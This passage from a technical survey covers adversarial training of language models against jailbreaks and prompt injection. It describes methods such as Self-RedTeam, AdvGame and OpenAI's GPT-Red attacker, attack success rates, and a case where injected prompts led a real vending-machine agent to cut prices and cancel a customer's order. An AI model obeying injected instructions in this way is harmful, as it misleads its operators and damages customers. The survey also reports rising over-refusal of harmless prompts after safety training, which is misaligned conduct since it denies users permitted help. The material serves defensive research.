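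| | Model trained on role-play | Model trained on encoded text |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play attack | 10% | 60% |
| Encoded attack | 60% | 10% |

If attackers are using role-play, the developer releases the first model. The attackers then switch to encoded text and succeed 60% of the time. The developer releases the second model, and the attackers switch back to role-play. Each update fixes the latest attack, but the success rate returns to 60% after each switch.

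Now suppose the developer runs both models and sends each request to one of them at random. Either attack then succeeds 35% of the time, so the attackers gain nothing by switching. If they also use the two attacks equally often, neither side can do better by changing its own strategy alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. A developer who wants a single model can train it on an equal mix of the two attacks, which prevents it from scoring well by resisting only half of them.

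### Training against a mixture of attackers

The simplest way to create a mixture is to train an adversarial population, which is several attackers trained at once from different random starting states. The defender trains against one attacker drawn at random each time. This is the random-draw objective with attackers that also learn. It works only if the attackers stay different, so developers may have to reward them for finding attacks that the others have missed.

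Policy-space response oracles, a method from research on game-playing agents, choose the mixture more carefully. A "policy" here is a trained player, and an "oracle" is a training run that produces a good reply to a given mixture of opponents. The method works in a loop:

1. Start with one attacker and one defender.
2. Run every attacker against every defender and record the success rates in a table.
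3. Calculate the equilibrium mixture for each side from the table.
4. Train a new attacker against the mixture of defenders and a new defender against the mixture of attackers. Add both to the table and return to step 2.

The loop can stop when neither new player does better than the mixture it was meant to improve on. The equilibrium also handles duplicate attackers better than failure-weighted draws, which give an attack a double share of the training if the set contains two copies of it. This is because the equilibrium depends only on what each attacker adds to the others.

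The method takes a lot of compute for large models. Ten rounds take 20 further training runs and leave 11 attackers and 11 defenders, which makes 121 pairs to test. A developer can avoid most of this work by keeping all the attackers but only one defender, and training that defender further each round. The developer then needs another way to weight the attackers, such as the defender's current failure rate against each one.

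A mixture also can't contain an attacker that nobody has trained yet. The Go program in the nine-round experiment could beat the attackers from every earlier round, so it had not lost its old defenses while learning new ones. It still lost to new attackers, and training against more of the old ones would probably not have prevented that.

### One model in both roles

In Liu and colleagues' own method, Self-RedTeam, a single language model plays both attacker and defender. As attacker, it rewrites plain requests, trying to disguise the harmful ones and make the harmless ones look suspicious. As defender, it answers the rewritten requests. In each role, the model can reason before it writes, and the other role doesn't see that reasoning.

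A separate judge decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether it was a refusal. The defender gains points for safe answers, for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. The attacker loses whatever the defender gains, so this part of the game is zero-sum. The attacker also gets points for keeping the original intent, so it can't win by turning a harmless request into a harmful one. Reinforcement learning then uses both roles' results to update the weights they share.

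Liu and colleagues prove that if this kind of training reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender's answer to every possible prompt is safe. They assume that a plain refusal scores zero and an unsafe answer scores below zero. If some prompt drew an unsafe answer, the attacker would use that prompt every time, and the defender could improve its score by refusing, so the two sides would not be at an equilibrium.

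The theorem covers every attack, including those nobody has thought of, but only if training reaches the equilibrium, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge may be hard in practice. "Safe" also means safe according to the judge, so a prompt that fools the judge can get through. The game they trained on has further rewards that the theorem doesn't cover.

### Separate attacker and defender models

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) objects to sharing weights between the attacker and the defender. A model that can write good attacks when asked in the right way is unsafe to release as a defender. Training for one role may also interfere with the other. A model learning to refuse may refuse to write attacks, leaving the defender nothing to practise on.

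The AdvGame method trains two models at the same time, an attacker and a defender, which can start from different points. The standard Llama 3.1 8B refused to write attacks, so the attacker started from a version without its refusals and the defender started from the standard version.

AdvGame also argues against the zero-sum reward. If the attacker gains whenever the defender does badly, it can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is a bad answer but harmless. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, so the attacker has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other.

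In each step, the attacker rewrites a request in two ways and the defender answers each version twice. A judge model compares answers in pairs and picks the better one, because language models compare two answers more reliably than they score one. The attacker and defender both learn from these choices. The run was limited to 48 hours on 16 H200 processors, half for generating text and half for training.

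Paulus and colleagues tested the defenders with three attacks that adapt to the model. PAIR and TAP rewrite jailbreaks in ordinary language, while GCG searches for a suffix to add to the prompt. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Model | Attack | Before training | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | TAP | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
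| Qwen2.5 7B | GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PAIR | 42.5% | 23.7% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TAP | 49.0% | 34.5% | 12.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GCG | 42.8% | 25.3% | 24.4% |

AdvGame did much better against the two attacks in ordinary language and no better against GCG. Its attacker writes only readable text, so the defender's training included no meaningless suffixes. This supports training against a set of attackers, because adding a suffix search as a second attacker would address a weakness that more rounds against the same attacker would probably not fix.

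As Llama became safer, it also answered fewer harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks. The share it answered fell from 98.8% to 69.9% with AdvGame and to 72.8% with Self-RedTeam. Qwen still answered 94.4% with AdvGame. On Arena-Hard, a test of general helpfulness, Llama's score rose from 33.6 to 41.0 with AdvGame but fell to 13.6 with Self-RedTeam.

AdvGame differs from Self-RedTeam in several ways besides separating the two models, so these results don't show that the separation caused the improvement. Paulus and colleagues also trained versions of AdvGame with one feature changed. The next table gives attack success rates for Qwen on three fixed collections of jailbreaks.

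| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker doesn't learn to attack | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores answers one at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| Latest weights generate the training text | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |
| Scores and a learning rule like Self-RedTeam's | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |

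The fifth version, the closest to Self-RedTeam, keeps the separate models and the new rewards but uses scores and a similar learning rule. It beat Self-RedTeam clearly on WildJailbreak but only slightly on the other two collections. Much of AdvGame's remaining advantage came from comparing answers in pairs and from generating the training text with a running average of recent weights, which made training more stable.

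A defender trained against an attacker that had learned only to format its output correctly did almost as well on HarmBench as one trained against a learning attacker, and about eight points worse on WildJailbreak. This weakens the case for training both sides together. A learning attacker helped, but less than the choice of judge did. Fixed collections of jailbreaks may understate the value of a learning attacker, however, because their prompts don't adapt to the defender.

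### GPT-Red

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced on July 15, 2026, is the largest attacker of this kind that any company has described. OpenAI reversed the arrangement discussed so far and trained one attacker against many defenders. Just as a varied set of attackers keeps a defender from specialising in one opponent, the variety of defenders kept GPT-Red from specialising in one model's weaknesses, so that OpenAI could use it on models that did not yet exist.

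OpenAI trained GPT-Red by reinforcement learning alongside a varied group of defender models. Each training scenario specified what counted as a successful attack and what the attacker could control, such as part of a file, a banner on a web page, the body of an email or the output of a tool. GPT-Red earned a reward when its attack succeeded. The defenders earned theirs by resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, so they could not earn it by refusing to work. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks.

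By the end of training, GPT-Red could break nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used it to generate prompt injections for training GPT-5.6. The defenders from the first stage had served mainly to improve GPT-Red. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases so that outsiders can't use its ability to attack. Paulus and colleagues give similar misuse concerns as one of their reasons for not sharing weights.

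Three tests measured how well GPT-Red does outside its training:

- On scenarios from an earlier public contest in prompt injection, which OpenAI rebuilt internally, GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios. Human testers found one in 13%.
- It attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulated copy, it got the real agent to cut an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.
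- In ten scenarios about stealing data from a coding agent, it succeeded in more of them than GPT-5.5 did with instructions to attack, and it used fewer tokens.

OpenAI had trained each new model since GPT-5.3 against weaker versions of the attacker, which grew stronger over about six months. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct prompt injection, where the attack comes from the user rather than from outside material, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one sixth as often as the best model from four months earlier. Its general abilities did not suffer, and it did not refuse legitimate tasks more often.

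Sol's headline failure rate of 0.05% against GPT-Red's attacks covers only direct injections. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that, in figures OpenAI added in August, indirect injections succeeded against Sol 3.77% of the time, about 75 times as often as direct ones. The rates for the other two GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, were 3.32% and 2.94%.

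The next model, GPT-6 Astra, narrowed that gap. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that it trained with a scaled-up version of the same approach and resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23%, and 99.99% of direct ones. The failure rate for indirect attacks fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of 18.

These rates are averages over single attempts. In 15 independent attempts, an attacker would succeed at least once about 44% of the time at Sol's rate and about 3% at Astra's. The true figures are probably lower because real attempts aren't independent. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports a 2.0% attack success rate after 15 attempts against Anthropic's Opus 5, on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. The two companies' figures come from different tests, so they don't show which model is safer.

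Training on one attacker's output, however strong the attacker, brings back the risk of overfitting. A model could score 99.99% by learning patterns in GPT-Red's attacks. OpenAI checked for this in jailbreak tests using held-out attackers, which had supplied no training data. A held-out attacker wrote half the prompts in each fixed test, and Astra refused a high share of the prompts overall. Astra also did better than earlier models against held-out attackers that adapt over several turns of conversation. The model passes that test only if it resists every attempt, so the score is closer to union accuracy than to an average.

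This is good evidence that the robustness extends beyond the training attackers, but the size of the gain is less certain. The attackers designed the fixed prompts to get past earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly on them. OpenAI also hasn't published a comparison between one very strong attacker and several weaker ones using the same total computing power, so it's unclear which approach is better. Besides using GPT-Red, OpenAI continues to have people inside and outside the company attack its models.

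## Spreading the training against one attacker over many machines

More machines can speed up training against any attacker a developer chooses. Generating attacks takes up most of the computation in adversarial training, and different machines can attack different examples at the same time. The speed-up is limited because the steps of each attack still have to run in order and the machines have to exchange results. Using many machines can also make the finished model less robust.

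### How the work divides

The developer first holds the attacker fixed. For images, this means choosing one attack procedure, such as PGD with four steps. For a language model, the developer can freeze a trained attacker. *Learning to Attack and Defend* does this whenever it trains the defender, and mixes harmless requests into each batch to discourage the defender from refusing everything.

Training on $M$ machines then repeats four steps:

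1. Every machine starts with the same weights and takes its own share of the training examples.
2. Each machine attacks its own examples and computes the gradient of the loss on the results.
3. The machines average their gradients, either through a central server or by passing partial sums around a ring.
4. Every machine applies the same update to its copy of the model, so the copies stay identical.

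If machine $i$ computes the gradient $g_i$, the combined gradient is

$$g = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} g_i$$

When the shares are the same size, this is essentially the gradient that a single machine would get from all the examples together.

Attack generation is easy to split across machines because the attack on one image doesn't depend on any other image. The machines search for attacks without communicating, and they exchange gradients only once per update, however many steps each attack takes. Stronger attacks require more computation between exchanges, so the exchanges take up a smaller share of the training time.

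The steps of each attack still have to run in order, and the next attacks can't start until the weights are updated. With a $k$-step attack, each update therefore takes $k+1$ gradient computations in a row, even with unlimited hardware. In *Concurrent Adversarial Learning for Large-Batch Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021) pointed out that even a one-step attack makes training at least twice as slow as ordinary training, however many processors the developer adds.

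A language model that writes attacks can avoid some of this waiting by making many independent attempts at once, but then it can't use failed attempts to improve later ones. Wallace and colleagues compared the two approaches using a model they had not trained to attack. With the same number of queries to the defender, the model succeeded more often when it repeatedly revised one attack than when it made independent attempts, especially with many queries. Independent attempts save time, but the developer needs more of them to find equally good attacks.

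### Distributed Adversarial Training

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Distributed Adversarial Training to Robustify Deep Neural Networks at Scale*, measured the speed-up for their method, DAT. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs. They compared one machine with six GPUs, the processors that do most AI computation, to six such machines connected by an ordinary 1-gigabit network. The attacks could change each colour value by up to 2 on the 0-to-255 scale, and used four PGD steps in training and ten in testing.

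The table gives the time for one epoch, a single pass through all the training images. "Layer-wise rates" are an adjustment to the learning rate that the next section explains.

| Training method | GPUs | Seconds per epoch | Of which communication | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-step attacks | 6 | 6,022 | none | 62.70% | 40.38% |
| Four-step attacks, no layer-wise rates | 36 | 1,932 | 865 | 57.09% | 34.02% |
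| Four-step attacks, layer-wise rates | 36 | 1,960 | 898 | 63.75% | 38.45% |
| One-step attacks | 6 | 1,544 | none | 58.99% | 40.78% |
| One-step attacks, layer-wise rates | 36 | 1,109 | 859 | 58.02% | 40.27% |

With four-step attacks and layer-wise rates, increasing the number of GPUs from six to 36 made an epoch 3.07 times as fast. The 36 GPUs used about twice as much GPU time in total, because they spent nearly half of each epoch exchanging gradients. Without this communication, the speed-up would have been 5.67, close to the ideal of six.

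A faster network recovers most of the difference. On a cluster with high-speed links, communication took 15 seconds per epoch instead of 898, and robust accuracy was practically the same. If the computation took as long as before, an epoch would last about 1,077 seconds, a speed-up of 5.6. Compressing the gradients from 32 bits per number to 8 worked less well. Communication still took 592 seconds, and accuracy on unaltered images fell from 63.75% to 56.53%.

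Robust accuracy was about two points lower with DAT than with training on one machine. Under AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, the drop was smaller, from 37.46% to 36.04%.

The table also shows that using fewer attack steps can save more time than adding machines. One machine using one-step attacks finished an epoch faster than six machines using four-step attacks, and its model had slightly higher robust accuracy. But the model was almost five points less accurate on unaltered images, and Zhang and colleagues found that robustness varied more between runs with one-step training. One-step training can also fail badly against stronger attacks, as it did in tests by Mądry and colleagues.

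Combining the two savings helped less than one might expect. With one-step attacks, going from 6 to 36 GPUs made an epoch only 1.4 times as fast, because communication took 859 of the remaining 1,109 seconds. An earlier project that Zhang and colleagues discuss used 30-step attacks on 128 GPUs, so computation took most of the time and communication mattered much less.

### The large-batch problem

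The single machine in this experiment updated the model after every batch of 512 images. Six machines could have split each batch, at about 85 images each, but this would have saved little time. They would have had to exchange gradients once per batch, or about 2,500 times per epoch. At the speed of their network, the exchanges alone would have taken about 5,400 seconds, nearly as long as the whole epoch on one machine.

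Small shares can also leave a GPU underused. Zhan, Wang and Xiong (2025) measured this in *Accelerating Adversarial Training on Under-Utilized GPU*, using a server with four powerful GPUs and a small image classifier. Attacking six batches of 128 images took about as long as attacking one batch, because fixed overhead, such as starting each operation on the GPU, took up most of the time.

DAT therefore gives each machine a full 512 images, which makes the combined batch 3,072. The model gets only about 417 updates per epoch instead of 2,500, or 12,500 instead of 75,000 over the 30 epochs. Each update is more accurate because it averages over more images, but there may be too few updates to train the model well. The developer can compensate with a higher learning rate, which makes each update larger, but too high a rate makes training unstable.

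Zhang and colleagues proved a bound on how quickly DAT converges, in which both effects appear. Leaving out the effect of compression, it is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla \Psi(\theta_t)\big\|^2 = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}} + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{MB}} + \gamma\right)$$

The left side is the average squared gradient of the training objective $\Psi$, which approaches zero as training settles. On the right, $T$ is the number of updates, $B$ is the number of images per machine, $\sigma$ measures the noise in the gradients, and $\gamma$ is the error from an imperfect search for attacks. Adding machines reduces the noise term. But if the number of epochs is fixed, $T$ falls in proportion to $M$, so the first term grows. Four times as many machines would halve the noise term and double the first one. (The proof assumes that each search for an attack has a single smooth peak,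 which deep networks don't guarantee.)

The remedy is to set the size of the update separately for each layer of the network:

$$\theta^{i}_{t+1} = \theta^{i}_{t} - \eta_t\,\tau\big(\|\theta^{i}_{t}\|\big)\,\frac{u^{i}_{t}}{\|u^{i}_{t}\|}$$

Here $\theta^i_t$ is the weights of layer $i$, $u^i_t$ is the unscaled update computed from the gradients, and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate. Dividing $u^i_t$ by its length leaves only its direction. The function $\tau$ is the length of the layer's weights, capped at 10, so each layer changes by about the same proportion.

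Suppose the learning rate is 0.01 and two layers both have weights of length 5. The gradient has length 100 in the first layer and 0.1 in the second. An ordinary update would change the first layer by 1 and the second by 0.001, so a rate high enough for the second would be much too high for the first. The layer-wise rule changes both by 0.05.

Researchers had already used this rule for ordinary training with large batches, and it also worked for adversarial training. The larger batch had lowered robust accuracy by six points, and the rule recovered more than four of them. It also recovered all of the lost accuracy on unaltered images and added only 28 seconds to each epoch.

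### Generating attacks ahead of the model

The machines can also work without waiting for one another. Some generate attacks continuously and put them in a queue, while another takes batches from the queue and updates the model. The batches can stay small, which avoids the large-batch problem. But the model keeps changing while the attacks are in the queue, so it trains on stale attacks, which target an earlier version of its weights.

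Bhat, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Towards Efficient Methods for Training Robust Deep Neural Networks*, built such a system for the handwritten digits in MNIST. It used one GPU to train the model and up to seven to generate attacks. With all eight, training was about five times as fast as on a single GPU. An eight-step attack takes about eight times as long to generate as to train on, so the seven GPUs were already producing attacks about as fast as the eighth could use them, and adding more would not have helped much.

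They sped up training by another factor of about five by using eight attack steps instead of 40. Together, the two changes cut training from 4 hours to 9 minutes, with about the same robust accuracy, around 90%. Eight steps was about the minimum. Networks trained with one or four steps looked robust under the attacks used in training but failed against others, because of the gradient masking described earlier.

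#### How stale is too stale

To measure the harm from stale attacks, Bhat and colleagues trained on one GPU and delayed every attack by a fixed number of updates. Delays of up to 32 updates did no noticeable harm. At 64, robust accuracy dropped from about 90% to about 5%. The network still resisted the stale attacks it was training on, but not fresh ones.

The attacks also looked different in the failed run, which had a delay of 64. Normally they changed pixels all over the image in a pattern that looked random, but here they formed a line that moved across the image and back. Bhat and colleagues compare this to playing rock-paper-scissors against someone whose moves arrive several turns late. A player who has been winning with rock plays it more often, and the opponent switches to paper, which arrives late. By the time the player has switched to scissors, the opponent is already preparing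 rock. Each side keeps responding to what the other used to do, like the defender in the earlier example who keeps switching between role-play and encoded text.

The network with a delay of 64 recovered when the researchers trained it for 300,000 updates instead of 60,000. Its accuracy under fresh attacks rose suddenly about halfway through. But a defender who needs five times as many updates loses most or all of the time the extra machines saved.

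The limit of 32 does not always hold, even for this network. In the system with eight GPUs, the training machine saved new weights for the others only once every 100 updates, so some attacks were probably more than 32 updates old, but the final network was still robust. A mixture of fresh and stale attacks may do less harm than attacks that are all equally stale.

The learning rate matters too. Liu and colleagues bounded how far the best attack on a given image can move while the model changes:

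$$\big\|x^{*}(\theta_t) - x^{*}(\theta_{t-s})\big\| \le \frac{L}{\mu}\,\eta\, s\, G$$

In this bound, $x^{*}(\theta_t)$ is the worst attacked image for the weights $\theta_t$, $s$ is the delay in updates, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $G$ is the largest possible gradient. $L$ measures how sensitive the attack is to the weights, and $\mu$ measures how sharply the loss peaks at the worst attack. Doubling the delay has the same effect on the bound as doubling the learning rate. A developer who raises the learning rate to cope with large batches can therefore expect stale attacks to do more harm.

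#### Small delays on images

Liu and colleagues' own method uses a delay of only one update. While the model trains on the current batch, the machines use the same weights to attack the next one. Training ResNet-50 on ImageNet with batches of about 32,000 images took 677 seconds, compared with 1,191 without the overlap and 622 for ordinary training. However, they aimed to improve accuracy on unaltered images, and they report no robust accuracy.

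Zhan and colleagues did test robustness. Their method, AttackRider, uses the spare capacity they had found in GPUs. It attacks several batches in a single operation, mixes the results, divides them into batches of the original size and trains on these one at a time. Only the first update uses fresh attacks. With six batches, the attacks in the last update are five updates old.

On CIFAR-10, AttackRider cut standard PGD training from 162 minutes to 47 on the same four GPUs. Robust accuracy went from 49.95% to 50.07%, and accuracy on unaltered images fell by less than a percentage point. Training that already used one-step attacks had less time to save, and AttackRider shortened it only from 36 minutes to 24.

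Zhan and colleagues also tried training on all six batches in one large update, which removes the staleness. Training took only 32 minutes, but robust accuracy fell to 45.70%. In this case, slightly stale attacks did far less harm than a large batch, although a layer-wise learning rate might have narrowed the gap.

AttackRider works best when the model is small compared with the hardware, and Zhan and colleagues don't recommend it for large language models. A large model keeps the GPUs busy with a single batch, so there is little spare capacity.

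### Asynchronous training of language models

The case for generating attacks separately from training is stronger for language models. A PGD attack takes the same number of steps on every image, but an agent may finish one task in two minutes and need ten for another. If 100 runs have to finish before the next update, and 99 take two minutes while the last takes ten, most of the machines sit idle for eight minutes. Many reinforcement learning systems therefore let machines start new runs immediately and train on whichever runs have finished.

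Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, used this arrangement to train a prompt-injection attacker and a defender, both 9-billion-parameter Qwen models. Of their 56 GPUs, 40 generated runs, 8 trained the attacker and 8 trained the defender. Each run recorded which weights had produced it, and the trainer rejected any run more than one version out of date. The researchers also kept earlier attackers and defenders and used them in some runs, so that each side would train against more than its latest opponent.

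This stage reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks from 41.3% to 25.8%. A further stage, in which the defender learned from stronger models' successful runs under attack, brought it down to 0.2%. The stages have to run one after another, so asynchronous training speeds up only one part of the process. The paper doesn't report the total time.

*From Strategy Search to Policy Learning* (2025) describes training an attacker and a defender in rounds. For a model of about 7 billion parameters, one round took about 1.5 hours on eight H800 GPUs, including the search for attacks, and all four rounds took about six hours. Most of the improvement came in the first two rounds, so a defender short of time could stop after about three hours. More machines could shorten each round, but the rounds have to run in order because each one starts from the models the previous one produced.

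#### Why old runs cause trouble

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own responses. A stale response came from an earlier version of the model, and the current version might be much more or less likely to give it. A common correction multiplies the response's effect on training by the importance ratio, which is the response's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the old one. If the current model is 1% more likely to choose each of 500 tokens, the ratio for the whole response is $1.01^{500}$, or about 145, so that one response could outweigh many others in the batch. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) identifies these large ratios as a reason stale data makes gradients noisier.

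In adversarial training, the attack goes stale along with the defender's response, because the defender responded using old weights and the attacker chose its attack to exploit those weights. Tests on mathematics or reasoning problems measure only the staleness of the responses, because the problems don't change as the model learns. Recent tests of this kind may therefore understate how much staleness harms a defender.

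Those measurements suggest small delays are safe. *DORA* (2026) describes a system that allows responses up to three versions old. Its models solved 58.9% of problems when the response was current and 55.6% when it was one version old, but the difference disappeared among problems of equal difficulty. Harder problems need longer responses, and the weights are more likely to change while the model is writing a long one.

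Training needs a correction when its data is many updates old. In *GAC* (2026), a standard reinforcement learning method called GRPO did worse as its data became staler, and training collapsed at a delay of 32 updates. A version that adjusts the gradients remained stable. With a delay of 16 updates, it scored 53.7% on seven reasoning tests with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 53.8% for training on fresh data.

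Discarding the stalest runs may remove a disproportionate number of hard problems, because these take longest, according to *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026). That paper separates the delay that builds up during a run from the delay while the finished run waits for the trainer. For a defender, the longest runs may be attacks that unfold over dozens of an agent's actions, which are among the attacks it most needs to learn from. CoER's strict limit could have this effect, though the CoER paper doesn't say whether it did. A developer can check by comparing the lengths of rejected and accepted runs. Shortening the queue is a safer way to reduce staleness, because it cuts only the waiting time.

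### Training a population in parallel

The methods so far speed up training against one attacker, or between one attacker and one defender. Policy-space response oracles, described in the previous section, train each new player against a mixture of the finished ones, so the series is slow even when each run is fast.

*Pipeline PSRO* (McAleer, Fox and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to train several members of the series at once. The simplest approach is to have every machine train a new player against the same mixture, but in the paper's tests this was only slightly better than training one player at a time, because the new players tend to learn much the same thing.

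The pipeline arranges the players in levels instead. Suppose there are three machines:

1. Machine A trains a player against the mixture of finished players.
2. Machine B trains against the finished players and A's unfinished one, and machine C trains against all of these and B's unfinished one.
3. When A's player stops improving, the developer freezes it and adds it to the finished players. B's player now has only finished opponents, and it has already had a head start.
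4. Machine A begins a new player at the top of the series.

Each player finishes its training against opponents that no longer change. The pipeline therefore keeps the original method's guarantee of eventually reaching a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, provided each training run finds the best possible reply. In an earlier parallel method, every level keeps changing, so small changes at the bottom can disrupt all the levels above. McAleer and colleagues found that this earlier method rarely converged.

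The speed-up is less than proportional to the number of machines, because some of what a player learns against opponents that are still training stops being useful once they change. In a small poker game, with three machines for each method, the pipeline reached a given standard almost twice as fast as the simplest parallel approach. In Barrage Stratego, a much larger board game with hidden pieces, a player trained with the pipeline won 71% of its games against existing programs.

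These were all games, and the guarantee may not extend to language models. It covers only zero-sum games, and neither AdvGame nor CoER uses zero-sum rewards. A developer could still use the pipeline to save time, for example by training a new attacker against a half-trained defender, but would have to rely on tests rather than the guarantee.

### Effect on the whole response

If training takes $W$ hours on the original hardware, extra machines make it $v$ times as fast, and the other steps take $F$ hours, the response time is

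$$R = F + \frac{W}{v}$$

The example below uses the ImageNet times, with 30 epochs of training, and assumes that the other steps take 72 hours in total.

| Training method | Training time | Whole response |
|---|---|---|
| 6 GPUs, four-step attacks | 50.2 hours | 122.2 hours |
| 36 GPUs, four-step attacks | 16.3 hours | 88.3 hours |
| 36 GPUs, four-step attacks, fast network (estimate) | 9.0 hours | 81.0 hours |
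| 6 GPUs, one-step attacks | 12.9 hours | 84.9 hours |

With 36 GPUs on the ordinary network, training is about three times as fast, but the whole response is only 28% shorter. In the earlier example, each day of delay allows 360 more successful attacks, so saving 33.9 hours would prevent about 500. Cutting the other steps from 72 hours to 38 would prevent as many without extra GPUs.

The saving grows with each failed attempt, reaching about 102 hours if a defender has to train three times before a model passes its tests. It is smaller if the defender can fine-tune an existing model instead of training a new one. If three epochs were enough, training would take 5.0 hours on 6 GPUs and 1.6 hours on 36, so the extra machines would save less than four hours of a response lasting about three days.

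The experiments in this section measured training time, and some measured only the speed of part of the training. None timed a full response, from the discovery of an attack to the release of a fix. The benefit to response time is therefore inferred from training speed, and its size depends heavily on how long the other steps take.

### One attacker at a time or several at once

A defender who faces several new attackers has to decide how to divide the machines. Suppose there are three attackers and 12 machines, and training against each attacker takes 120 machine-hours. All 12 machines can work on one attacker at a time, or three groups of four can each take one attacker. In the table, "half efficiency" means that 12 machines working together do only as much as six fully efficient machines would, while groups of four still work at full efficiency.

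| Plan | First fix | Second fix | Third fix | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, full efficiency | 10 hours | 20 hours | 30 hours | 20 hours |
| Three groups | 30 hours | 30 hours | 30 hours | 30 hours |
| One at a time, half efficiency | 20 hours | 40 hours | 60 hours | 40 hours |

If the 12 machines work together at full efficiency, taking one attacker at a time is better, because two of the fixes arrive earlier and the third arrives no later. At half efficiency, only the first fix arrives earlier, and the last takes twice as long as it would with three groups. The two approaches have the same average arrival time when the 12 machines work together at two-thirds efficiency.

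In Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, six machines on an ordinary network trained 3.07 times as fast as one, an efficiency of 51%. The estimated efficiency on a fast network was about 93%. A defender with an ordinary network might therefore do better to split the machines into separate groups, while one with a fast network could use them all against one attacker.

The attackers may also differ in how much harm they do, and one urgent attack can justify using all the machines together, even inefficiently. Suppose fixes for the three attackers would prevent 300, 40 and 20 successful attacks a day. If all the machines train against one attacker at a time, at half efficiency and starting with the most harmful, about 367 of these attacks succeed before all the fixes are ready. If the machines are split into three groups, 450 succeed. But if each fix would prevent 120 attacks a day, splitting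 the machines is better, with 450 successful attacks instead of 600.

These calculations treat each fix as available as soon as its training ends, but the defender still has to test and release it. If that takes two days, fixes that finish training ten hours apart will probably go out in the same release, and the advantage of an early first fix disappears.

The calculations also assume that the fixes don't interfere with one another. When the machines take one attacker at a time, each round of training starts from the previous model and may weaken its existing defences, a problem known as forgetting, which the next section covers. Splitting the machines into three separate groups avoids forgetting during training but produces three models, each resistant to one attacker, and the defender usually needs one model that resists all three. Averaging the models' weights or combining their answers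 might not preserve all three defences, and none of the experiments above tested this.

The groups can avoid merging models at the end by training one shared model throughout. Each group runs its own attacker, and all 12 machines average their gradients at every update, which amounts to training on the average objective from the previous section. The defender gets a single model after about 30 hours if the machines work together efficiently, or 60 hours at half efficiency. This approach provides no early fix for the most urgent attack, and the model may resist each attacker less well than a specialist would.

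## Adding a defence without losing the earlier ones

Defenders who deal with attacks one at a time usually use continual robust training to avoid training a new model from scratch for each. They train a model once against the attacks known at the start, then fine-tune it briefly whenever a new one appears. These updates are quick, but each one changes weights that the earlier defences depend on.

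### Fine-tuning on the newest attack alone

Dai and colleagues measured the loss of earlier defences on CIFAR-10. Their defender discovers four attack types in turn: $\ell_2$, spatial distortion, $\ell_\infty$ and recolouring. Initial training lasts 100 epochs and each update ten. In the simplest version, each update uses only the newest attack. The table gives robust accuracy after each stage.

| Latest training | $\ell_2$ | Spatial | $\ell_\infty$ | Recolouring | All four (union) | Hours |
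|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ (initial) | 69.70% | 2.08% | 28.41% | 44.94% | 1.24% | 8.68 |
| Spatial | 45.45% | 54.50% | 6.09% | 41.98% | 5.87% | 2.78 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 70.53% | 11.17% | 41.63% | 63.46% | 7.74% | 1.57 |
| Recolouring | 66.47% | 3.93% | 29.60% | 69.03% | 2.49% | 3.11 |

Each update worked against the attack it targeted. But the spatial update cut $\ell_2$ accuracy from 69.7% to 45.45%, and the $\ell_\infty$ update then cut spatial accuracy from 54.5% to 11.17%. By the end, the model was almost as vulnerable to spatial distortion as it had been before the defender knew of that attack. The updates took seven and a half hours and raised union accuracy by about one percentage point.

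This happens because the loss on the new attack doesn't measure how well the model resists the old ones, so training can overwrite whatever resisted them. McCloskey and Cohen described the same effect in small neural networks in 1989 and called it catastrophic interference. How much a model forgets seems to depend on how similar the attacks are. The $\ell_\infty$ update restored the lost $\ell_2$ accuracy, probably because both attacks change colour values, while spatial distortion moves parts of the picture.

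Some of the loss may come from a real conflict between attacks. Networks that Dai and colleagues trained from scratch on $\ell_2$ and spatial attacks together reached 57.8% to 62.2% under $\ell_2$, well short of 69.7%. By that comparison, at least half of the 24-point drop was still avoidable forgetting.

An update can also remove protection that the defender didn't know the model had. The spatial update cut accuracy under the $\ell_\infty$ attack from 28.41% to 6.09% before the defender had discovered that attack, so a test on the known attacks would not have revealed the loss.

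### Replaying the earlier attacks

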